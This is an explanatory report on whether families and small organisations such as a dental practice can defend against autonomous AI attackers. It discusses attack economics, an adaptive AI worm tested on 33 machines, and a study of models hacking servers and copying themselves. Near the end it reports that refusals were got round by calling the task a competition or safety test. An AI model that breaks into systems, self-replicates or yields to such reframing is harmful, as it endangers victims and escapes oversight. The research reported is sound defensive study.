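# Whether individuals and small organisations can defend their own systems against autonomous AI attackers

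## What there is to defend, and what would count as defending it

An autonomous attacker is an AI agent that carries out most steps of a computer break-in itself. It looks for a weakness in somebody's device or account, gets in, and takes or damages what it finds. A person may have set the goal, or no person may be involved. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (PBS News, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that works on its own to handle tasks for humans. Most agents today are built on a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. In an agent, the model can also type commands, open files and web pages, and read the results before choosing the next step.

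Small targets are households and organisations that, unlike large companies and governments, have no security staff of their own. Whether they can defend themselves against autonomous attackers depends on what they own, how attacks reach it, and what counts as defending it.

### What small targets own

The first of two invented examples is a family with a dozen connected devices: four phones, two laptops, a tablet, a television, a games console, a smart speaker, a doorbell camera and a printer. They all reach the internet through one router, the box that connects the home to its broadband line. The family has had the same router for nine years.

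The family has fewer devices than the average American household. Parks Associates' *The connected home has entered its replacement era* reports an average of 17.8 connected devices per US internet household in early 2026. IT Brief Australia's *Australian homes face 29 daily cyberattacks amid smart device boom* (2025) reports 22 devices per Australian home and about 29 attempted attacks a day, up from 10 a year earlier. Those figures come from Bitdefender, which sells security software, and Netgear, which sells routers. The attack figure also counts attempts rather than break-ins, so it is good evidence of constant probing but not of harm.

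Much of what an attacker would want from the family is held outside the house, in email, bank and photo accounts. Email matters more than people expect, because other services send their password resets there. Some of the family's information is held by companies they dealt with once and forgot. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), asked victims of hacking how the offender had reached their personal information. They named a company's or organisation's customer database in 28% of incidents, a social media or messaging account in 26%, and their own email in 16%.

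The second case is a dental practice with nine people and no IT staff. It has everything the family has, plus several thousand patient records, an appointment book, a payroll, a bank account for paying suppliers, and an X-ray machine whose computer runs an old version of Windows because the imaging software needs it. The practice manager installs updates when there is a quiet afternoon.

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), the computer scientist Butler Lampson divides what people want from security into secrecy, integrity, availability and accountability. A medical practice needs all four. An intruder who copies the patient records breaks secrecy, one who changes the account number on a supplier's invoice breaks integrity, and one who locks the appointment book breaks availability, so the practice can't see patients. Without accountability, the practice can't tell which records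 an intruder opened, so it doesn't know whom to warn.

### How attacks reach them

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an IT system that an attacker can exploit (*Common cyber attacks*, 2016). Some vulnerabilities are flaws, which are mistakes in the design or code. Others are features that work as intended but can be misused. Users also create vulnerabilities, for example by keeping a default password or leaving a laptop on a train.

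A patch is the maker's fix for a flaw. It helps only once it is installed, by a person or automatically, and the time between its release and its installation on a device is the patch gap. The gap may be a few days on the family's phones, but it may never close on the router, because manufacturers stop writing patches for old models. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it, so there is no patch to install. In 2016 the NCSC reported prices of hundreds of thousands of pounds for a zero-day, so well-funded attackers held most of them. But once a zero-day became public, reusable attacks followed, sometimes within days, and anybody who had not yet patched was exposed.

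Many attacks need no flaw in the software. Phishing is a fraudulent attempt to trick people into revealing information or installing harmful software, according to the UK's Department for Education, and it can come by email, text message, phone call or QR code. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly government study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that phishing was by far the most common kind of attack on British organisations, with 38% of businesses reporting it. Ransomware is harmful software that freezes or takes control of the victim's data until the victim pays. The British police site ProtectUK notes that the criminals often threaten to publish the data too. A good backup would let a dentist restore stolen records but wouldn't stop the criminals from publishing them.

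Attackers also choose their victims in different ways. In an opportunistic attack, the attacker scans large parts of the internet, or sends the same email to a million addresses, and hits whoever has a certain weakness. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a victim and studies it, sometimes for months. The NCSC warns that targeted attacks often do more damage because they are tailored to the victim's systems and staff. In 2016 it advised every organisation on the internet to assume it would suffer an opportunistic attack. Few small targets had much reason to expect a targeted one, because they were usually not worth the time it would take an attacker.

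Autonomous attackers weaken that distinction because they combine a worm's reach with a human intruder's ability to adapt. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The WannaCry worm of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, at almost no cost per victim, but its methods were fixed in advance, and a patch that had been available for months was enough to protect a computer from it. A human intruder is slow and expensive but can look around, notice that one approach has failed and try another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI-driven attacker can both spread and adapt in these ways, and describes a worm the researchers built that worked out a separate attack for each machine on an isolated test network. Patching one hole blocks one route, but such a program can look for another.

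### What would count as defending it

No one can make a system impossible to break into, including the companies with the largest security teams, so a small target's defence should not be judged by that standard. Lampson argues that perfect security is out of reach because secure systems are complicated, and so contain mistakes, and because security gets in the way of other things people want to do. He also thinks it is the wrong goal. Most people live quite happily in houses that are easy to break into. A safe deposit box protects jewellery very well against a determined thief, but hardly anyone keeps everyday belongings in one because it is too expensive and inconvenient.

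What people do in practice, on Lampson's account, is weigh the cost of protection against the risk of loss, and the risk of loss is the cost of recovering multiplied by the probability of having to. That gives three measures of a meaningful defence: the yearly chance of a break-in (*p*), the size of the loss when one happens (*L*), and what the protection itself takes in money, time and skill (*C*). A rough yearly total is

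*C* + *p* × *L*

Suppose a ransomware attack would cost the dental practice £20,000 in lost appointments and repairs, and the chance of one is 3% a year. Removing that risk entirely is worth £600 a year, and a £2,000 security service would be a poor buy. If cheap agents pushed the chance up to 15%, removing the risk would be worth £3,000 and the same service would pay for itself. (All the sums here are made up.)

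The formula leaves out at least two things. It averages losses over time, but a practice that could absorb £600 every year might still close after losing £20,000 in one week. It also omits losses that fall on other people, such as the practice's patients. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, observe that a company is rarely liable for what a leak costs its customers, so it can rationally leave those costs out of its calculation.

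There are figures for all three measures, though none fits perfectly. On the chance of a break-in, DSIT and the Home Office found that 17% of micro businesses, the practice's size class, had suffered at least one cyber crime in the past year. Nearly all of that was phishing. Only 3% of businesses of all sizes had suffered any other kind of cyber crime, which is closer to what most people mean by a break-in. The survey covers only crimes the victims noticed. For households, the ONS, in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (mostly hacking and viruses) in the year to June 2026, or about 17 for every thousand people aged 16 and over.

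Most losses are small, but a few are large. The median cost of a British business's most disruptive breach was £0, while 5% of micro and small businesses put theirs at £4,000 or more. The departments caution that a survey of this size captures the rare, very expensive cases poorly, and those are the ones that would close a dental practice. Losses to individuals from fraud, a wider category than hacking, follow the same pattern. The ONS found that 70% of victims who lost money lost less than £250, and 1% lost £10,000 or more.

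The third measure, the time and skill that defence takes, is the one people neglect, perhaps because no one is billed for it. A practice manager who spends an hour on router settings has an hour less to run the practice, and skill is harder to find than money. Lampson blamed the poor state of computer security on the fact that protection is expensive to set up and annoying to live with, so people learn by trial how much of it they can skip.

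Small targets can defend themselves, by a more useful standard than invulnerability, if they end up no worse off than they were before cheap agents arrived. Researchers who study conflict between states take a similar approach. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) focuses on whether and how AI shifts the balance between attack and defence, whichever side had the advantage to begin with. For a small target, "no worse off" has to cover all three measures together. For example, a family that suffers no more break-ins than before but now spends every Sunday evening checking its accounts is worse off.

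A weakness of this standard is that the result depends on the baseline year. Computer misuse against people in England and Wales was 54% lower in the year to June 2026 than in 2017, the earliest comparable year, but 23% higher than a year earlier, according to the ONS. The ONS attributes the recent rise to more unauthorised access to personal information and does not link it to AI. The 2025 baseline seems fairer, since reports of criminals handing whole attacks to AI begin around that summer. The share of British businesses suffering any cyber crime barely changed over the same period, from 20% to 19%, but the interviews for that survey ended in December 2025, before the agents of 2026 existed. The standard also lets a poorly protected organisation, such as a practice with an unpatched X-ray computer, count as defended if it is no worse off than before.

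### Own effort and inherited protection

Some protection depends on people installing updates, choosing decent passwords, keeping backups and turning on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Many people do not take these steps. In the year to March 2025, 48% of people in England and Wales told the ONS that they used two-factor authentication to protect their bank and card details, up from 39% a year earlier. In late 2025, 43% of British micro businesses required two-factor authentication.

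Users can also have inherited protection, which a device maker, account provider or bank supplies without their doing anything. Examples are a phone that patches itself overnight and an email account that blocks most phishing messages. Murphy and Stone describe the security spending of the biggest technology companies as trickling down to the people who use Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure. Banks supply a different kind, a loss limit, which is anything that caps the damage after the event. Victims of bank and card fraud got all their money back in 85% of the cases with a loss. Lampson saw the advantage of effortless protection more than twenty years ago, when he wrote that firewalls and antivirus programs were the only really successful security products and that their designers had taken care to require no setup by the user.

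The distinction matters because the answer can differ between the two. The family might do nothing right and still come through unharmed because its phones and its bank protected it. It could also lose its details through a shop's customer database, however careful it was. The practice gets less protection from others, because no one else is responsible for its old imaging computer or its patient files. It can pay an outside company to look after them, as 44% of micro businesses do, but it has to choose that company and trust it.

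American policy has varied on who should be responsible for cybersecurity. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), set out to shift the burden from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best placed to reduce risk, partly by making software companies liable for insecure products. In its strategy of March 2026, the White House wrote that every American "should take practical steps to protect themselves and their families", though it added that citizens do not stand alone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), considers the new approach to regulation one of the clearest breaks with the 2023 strategy, and notes that the administration had already reversed a plan for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the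 federal government.

### Two expectations

Some people expect small targets to be overrun. *The coming AI personal security nightmare*, an essay on a programmer's blog, argues this about individuals. It used to be enough to avoid being the easiest victim around, because an expert could still break in but wouldn't bother. Cheap agents with an expert's skill would change that. Murphy and Stone make a similar argument about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. These habits define the group, so it includes some sizeable firms as well as dentists. Murphy and Stone expect a sharp rise in attacks on such organisations and only limited help from AI in defending them.

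The opposite hope is that better software will protect people without their effort. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe a future in which AI finds and repairs flaws before a program reaches its users, and later repairs them in networks that are already running. They call all of this speculation and warn that attackers may pull ahead first. Murphy and Stone think something like it is conceivable for Google and its peers, but they doubt it for everyone else, largely because the repairs may not reach them. The family's phones would install the repairs overnight, but the router in the hallway would get none if its maker has stopped sending them, however good AI became at writing them.

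## Why small targets were often left alone, and what cheap agents change

An unpatched nine-year-old router is easy to break into, yet many families keep one for years without any harm that they know of. In 2010, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley observed in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that close to two billion people used the internet, often without basic precautions, but only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. His explanation was that attacking most people individually would have cost more than it brought in, but AI agents are now lowering that cost.

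### The attacker's sum

An attack made for money pays when

*p* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds (in the defender's formula earlier, it was the yearly chance of a break-in), *V* is what the attacker expects to take from a success, and *c* is the marginal cost of attack, or the cost of trying one more victim. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states the same condition more generally, as a requirement that the average gain over all attempts, including failures, exceed the cost.

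Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into the dental practice and would make $5,000 by succeeding. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected return is $500. If the attempt needs $2,000 of skilled labour, the attacker loses $1,500 on average and leaves the practice alone. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the attacker makes $480 on average, so the practice is worth attacking even though its security hasn't changed.

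The practice could make itself harder to break into. If patches and two-factor authentication cut *p* to 0.2%, the expected return falls to $10, so a $20 attack is no longer profitable, but a $2 attack still is. To deter a $2 attack, the practice would have to get *p* below 0.04%, and to deter a two-cent attack, below 0.0004%. As *c* approaches zero, a dentist can't get *p* low enough to make attacks unprofitable. The practice would still benefit from a lower *p*, which means fewer break-ins, and from measures that limit its losses, such as an offline backup.

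### Why most people escaped

Some attacks have always cost little per victim. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, as with spam and worms. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of victims, because each one takes some work. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on Herley's 2010 paper, compares the two. A documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. The same amount would pay for an hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 victims.

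Herley told a workshop that year that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. With a non-scalable attack, the attacker has to find victims who are visibly much richer than average, which rules out nearly everyone.

This is why so many bad security habits did people no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it might get an attacker into an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth. An attacker who wants to make a living from a million people has to make money on the average one, so it doesn't pay to look for each person's weakest point, which is all that an attacker targeting one person needs.

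Attackers also had trouble telling who was worth the effort. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. Herley calculates that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. By comparison, on the figures he cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, after decades of work on the test. The requirement loosens as attempts get cheaper. If each one costs a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign only has to be five times as common.

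*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses the term "false positives" for people who take up an attacker's time and then pay nothing. The first email of a scam costs almost nothing to send, but the long conversation that follows used to need a person. So did researching where somebody went to school, or writing a phishing message that mentions the victim's real colleagues. A language model does this reading and writing cheaply, so much of what was non-scalable in 2010 no longer is. Some tasks are still non-scalable, such as getting close enough to a victim's screen to read it.

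Attackers also bear the cost of developing an attack before they reach the first victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers mostly ignored the smaller one. Allodi and Massacci used similar reasoning to predict that mass attackers would be slow to take up new flaws, would prefer the easy ones and would usually settle for one per version of a program. Data on real mass attacks supported these predictions. The dental practice's imaging software may have been safe because so few people use it.

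To test whether AI changes this, Carlini and colleagues gave a language model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, which they considered too expensive for a real attacker in 2025, but they expected prices to fall. They had already found a small model that was both better at spotting passwords in emails and more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4.

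AI could also raise *V*. In another of their experiments, a model read the published emails of employees at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and worked out unaided that one of them was having an affair. An attacker with such a model could look for whatever each victim would pay most to keep quiet, instead of making the same demand of everyone, as in ordinary ransomware attacks. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, so this too was expensive at 2025 prices.

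### What an attack costs in 2026

Researchers who build attacking agents have begun to publish what they spend. *Mako* (2026) reports $479 for a campaign against 104 test websites, or about $4.61 each. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports between $72 and $149, depending on the model and set-up, for testing a practice version of a company network. A junior human tester would have charged $1,200 to $2,400 for comparable work. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports about $0.70 per run for its prototype, in which a language model carries out the attack. Guan and colleagues built a worm with a marginal cost near zero.

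These figures suggest that the cost of work on a network falls by a factor of ten or twenty, not the hundred in the invented example. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures the spending of both attacking and defending agents, counts the AI model and paid lookups but also leaves out servers, storage and the time of the people who check the results. Laboratory targets are also always built with a way in, which real websites may not have. If a $4.61 attempt succeeded on only one real website in a hundred, each break-in would cost $461.

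Free and locally run models may also lower the cost of attacks. *PentestChain* (2026) examines whether they can reduce the price of a security test to zero for organisations that can't afford one. If they can, attackers will save the same money.

Attackers can also raise *p* by using more computation or a newer model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated attack against a company network, which takes 32 steps to complete. Giving a model ten times as much computation improved its results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. With the same amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026.

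Attacks that use AI agents still need some human labour. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". But one person can probably watch several agents, which spreads the cost of their wage over more victims.

### Many cheap attempts

A low *p* gives less protection against an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

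1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2% of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 500 attempts in a year will succeed.

Real attempts are not independent. Most mass attacks repeat one technique, so they typically all fail against a given target or all succeed, as Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If the practice has patched the flaw that 500 attacks use, all 500 fail. An average *p* of 0.2% can also hide differences between targets. It might mean that one practice in 500 is vulnerable and the rest are not, in which case more attempts of the same kind would only breach the same practice again. Either way, the true figure for a typical practice is far below 63%. Agents bring it closer to 63% to the extent that they try something different each time, though agents built on the same model may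 well try the same things.

Lohn is fairly optimistic about defence even so, because the effects of layers of protection multiply. If the practice adds a layer that stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, *p* falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. The chance of a break-in over 500 independent attempts then falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 5,000 attempts to get back to 63%. In his model, a few more layers can offset millions more attempts. He adds that each layer may cost money, slow people down or annoy them, so a nine-person practice is unlikely to have many.

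His results are less reassuring for defenders when the attacker learns. If a layer stays broken once the attacker has found a way through it, the numbers of attempts needed for each layer are added instead of multiplied. Passing two layers that each fail 2% of the time would take about 2,500 independent attempts on average, but only 98 for an attacker who remembers what worked.

The defender then has to rely on detecting the attacker. In one of Lohn's examples, a system has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers breaches the system is less than 5%. But nobody is monitoring the family's router. If the chance of detection were 0.5% and everything else stayed the same, a single attacker would get through undetected about a quarter of the time.

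### Murphy and Stone's argument

Murphy and Stone put the economics together into a prediction about trailing-edge organisations. Their argument has four steps.

The argument starts from the claim that there were always plenty of weak victims. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even Equifax, a credit-reporting company with its own security staff, missed one old application in 2017 when it patched most of its systems against a known flaw, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit had pointed out the company's patching problems years before.

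They also argue that a shortage of skilled people kept the number of attacks down. Choosing a victim, getting in and finding a way around an unfamiliar network all took human judgement. Research they cite found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Many of the people who could do it could also get well-paid, legal jobs in software, and the fear of arrest put off others.

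AI removes the shortage of skilled attackers. An agent can run an attack without supervision, and a chatbot can coach a beginner through the parts that used to take years of study. Agents may also make culprits harder to identify, because investigators rely on clues that people leave, such as reused code, working hours and personal habits.

Finally, weak defenders don't invest in security until they are attacked. A year without an attack gives a firm no reason to raise its security budget for the next, and waiting was a reasonable risk while attackers were scarce. Murphy and Stone therefore expect attacks to increase before defences do.

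More recent work supports the third step. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) concludes that the skill needed to attack has dropped sharply and that the short-term effect favours attackers, although the same tools may eventually make good defence more widely available. Murphy and Stone assumed that criminals would get models willing to help them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that criminals will, because a model's safeguards fail once an attacker runs a private copy. It adds that agents needn't be expert hackers, because an attacker with thousands of targets can profit from a small success rate.

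However, when Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that AI companies publish, they found that criminals mostly used models to speed up familiar work and rarely for new kinds of attack. This finding offers little reassurance to a practice that is vulnerable to familiar attacks.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small 2025 survey in which security experts and forecasters considered a world where AI gives many moderately skilled attackers the abilities of the best. Their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold in that scenario, to tens of billions of dollars. These are guesses about a hypothetical, but they suggest that the respondents thought skill was a real constraint on attackers.

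### When both sides spend more

A well-known model gives a more hopeful answer. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws in the same software. Suppose the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can still use is

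*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, because the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, and helps the defender later, once the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

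The model assumes that no new flaws appear in the meantime and that the two sides find flaws independently. If they instead use similar tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better, because fewer flaws are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that AI that finds flaws automatically could favour either side in the short run. They expect it to favour defence decisively if the tools ever find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers add new ones.

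The family's phones could reach the later phase that favours defence, but the practice's imaging computer may not. If the defender still fixes only one flaw in ten while the attacker goes from finding one to finding all ten, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 0.9 to 9, and that later phase never arrives. Murphy and Stone object to applying such results to trailing-edge organisations for this reason, since the results assume a defender who responds.

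The model also leaves out the patch gap, since it counts a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to turn public descriptions of flaws into working attacks much faster. A maker that finds and announces more flaws could then leave the customers who are slowest to update worse off, at least until they do.

### Getting paid

The second step of Murphy and Stone's argument, that a shortage of skilled labour limited attacks, seems the weakest. They infer it mainly from the fact that vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers. But attacks may instead have been few because some other step was always harder than breaking in.

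Herley makes this case for households. A thief with somebody's bank password can transfer money out, but the bank can reverse the transfer when it discovers the fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Access to computers was also plentiful. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers, or less than 20 cents each.

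The cost of cashing out can go into the sum separately. Call it *m*, the cost of turning one successful break-in into money the attacker can spend. The attack pays when

*p* × (*V* − *m*) > *c*

Even if *c* falls to zero, the attack pays only if *V* is larger than *m*. If *m* is $1,000, an invented figure, a family that would yield $300 isn't worth robbing however cheap the agent is, but a practice that would yield $5,000 is. Cheap agents leave this protection in place as long as they don't also lower *m*.

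Ransomware has already made it easier, to some extent, for criminals to collect money from victims. The victim pays the criminal directly, usually in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, and no bank can reverse the payment. Herley treated ransomware as one more possible strategy, which worked best on people without good backups. His argument probably still holds up better for a family whose money is in a bank than for a practice that can't see patients until it gets its appointment book back.

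Ransoms still take work to collect. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks*, some attackers say they are now too busy to collect what they have demanded. This is an anecdote, but it is what one would expect if AI had sped up break-ins but not collection. Attackers who are short of time will probably focus on the victims who can pay most, which helps small targets only if the attackers choose before doing the damage. If an agent has already locked a small organisation's files, being a low priority doesn't help, and the organisation may have nobody to negotiate with.

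Another reply is that poor victims pay too little to bother with. *Ransomware 3.0* argues instead that criminals went after large organisations because skilled labour was expensive, and that automation makes smaller ones profitable. These claims could both be true at different values of *m*. But an attack can earn almost nothing per victim and still do great harm. Murphy and Stone put the economic damage from WannaCry at more than $4 billion, while its victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' Bitcoin address, roughly a dollar for each infected computer. The motive for that attack is still unclear, so it may not have been run as a business.

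Finally, attackers may hold back on purpose to avoid doing so much damage that governments have to come after them. Murphy and Stone respond that restraint requires coordination, which gets harder as cheap attacks bring in more people. Attackers also can't tell in advance how much damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had never meant to cause widespread shortages.

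Murphy and Stone's answer is convincing for large victims, but attackers' restraint never gave a dentist much protection. No government would mobilise over one dentist's locked appointment book, so attackers who want to avoid attention have good reason to prefer small targets. The ordinary risk of arrest is a better deterrent, and agents may not remove it entirely. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually, and AI companies look for and report on abuse by criminals who rent their models.

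## What autonomous agents have done to small networks

AI companies can look for criminals who rent their models, but they can't see what somebody does with a model on a private computer. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone can download and run it. The researchers behind the adaptive worm in the first section wanted to know whether these free models were too weak to threaten anybody. They say on their research group's website, CleverHans, that they doubted the public debate about AI policy had judged this correctly.

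Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests on networks that researchers built to be broken into. Real attacks are closer to what a family or a dental practice would face, but reports of them are less clear about what the AI did.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers). The machines stood in for servers, office computers and smart devices, and their software ranged from recent versions of Linux to Windows Server 2008. The team planted at least one weakness in every machine, either a known software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one computer inside the network, gave it no information about the others, and left it alone for seven days.

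The worm's AI model dates from 2025 and fits on a single data-centre graphics card. Models of this size lose track of long tasks, and earlier researchers had dismissed them as attackers partly for that reason. Without retraining the model, the team wrote software around it that kept notes on what the worm had tried, broke the attack into stages and looked up facts about known flaws. After taking over a machine, the worm installed a copy of itself there, and the copy searched for more victims.

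On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4. A typical run produced about five generations of copies. The number of infected machines grew steadily at first and then more slowly, as the easy targets ran out.

The worm's individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code. Another copy could then try the same machine, and the researchers attribute much of the worm's success to these repeated attempts.

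A week of attempts still left about ten of the 33 machines uncaptured. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts on each machine would have captured about 31. Some machines were evidently much harder than others for this model, and trying again helped less with those. This fits the previous section's doubt about whether agents built on the same model really try different things.

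The worm had its lowest success rates, between 34% and 49%, with websites, with stolen passwords and with gaining full control of Windows machines. It struggled with Windows partly because most of a language model's training text about running Windows is written for a person clicking on menus. This weakness might have helped protect the practice's Windows computers in 2025, but it is a poor defence to rely on because Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes.

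In a further test relevant to the patch gap, the team added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, that information included instructions for exploiting them, so the test measured how well the worm follows published instructions, which is easier than working out an attack from a patch announcement. Even so, an attacker like this one could need only days to exploit a newly published flaw, which puts a practice manager who delays installing patches at risk.

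The main runs made spreading easier for the worm by letting all its copies send their questions to a shared pool of graphics cards. The laboratory didn't have enough cards to give each imitation network its own. In a separate test, the worm had to install its own model on a captured machine with a suitable card, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers say the main runs may therefore overstate how fast the worm would spread.

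Neither the family nor the practice owns a card of that kind, but this doesn't protect them. A copy on a machine without one can send its queries to any infected machine it can reach that has one. A cheap camera or an office laptop can then serve as a foothold for a model it couldn't run itself.

None of the 33 simulated machines had antivirus software, a firewall or any monitoring, and the network had an unrealistic number of planted weaknesses. The worm made no attempt to hide, because the team left out features that would have helped it do so. A real network might have detected such a noisy worm, though a criminal would have built a quieter one. On CleverHans, the researchers write that such a worm can take over "laptops, cameras and everything else online", which goes well beyond what they tested. David Lie, a Toronto professor who knew of the work but wasn't directly involved, called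 it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American and drew the narrower lesson that researchers should develop countermeasures sooner.

### Breaking in and copying the model

A month earlier, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, had tested whether a model could break into a server and leave a complete, working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In each, an agent received the address of a server hosting a small website with one easy flaw. It had to find the flaw, obtain login details, copy the model across and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

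Anthropic's Claude models couldn't copy their own weights, because the company keeps those on its own systems, so they copied a free model from the Qwen family instead. The Qwen models copied themselves. The last two columns below leave out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Runs refused | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
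| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (free) | 77 of 124 | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (free, smaller) | 11 of 59 | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

The study emphasises the last column, where Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. For the dental practice, the column before it matters more, because an intruder with full control of a server can copy the patient records or lock the appointment book, whether or not it can also install a language model. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gained full control every time. Later models improved mostly at installing the language model.

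However, the servers were very easy to break into. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the website held login details for the machine it ran on. Real websites rarely hold such details, so an attacker who got into one would usually need several more steps to control the machine.

Leaving out refusals also makes the rates look higher. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 7% of runs instead of 19%. But a refusal only delays a determined attacker. The researchers could often get around refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test, and anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to refuse less.

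In one demonstration, researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. A single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate. In more controlled runs with the larger Qwen model, copies at the second step produced another working copy 9% of the time, and copies at the third step did so 6% of the time.

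Outside experts were not very alarmed. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that malicious programs have copied themselves between computers for decades. Copying a language model this way was new, but O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory and noted that the researchers had planted the flaws. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar techniques than about AI getting out of control. The table supports them, since the models were most reliable at breaking in, which is the familiar part.

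Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have large enough graphics cards. They also cite AISI work in which models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though no model tried it spontaneously. For now, the more likely danger to a small target is an agent that a person has told to attack.

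### Attacks with many steps

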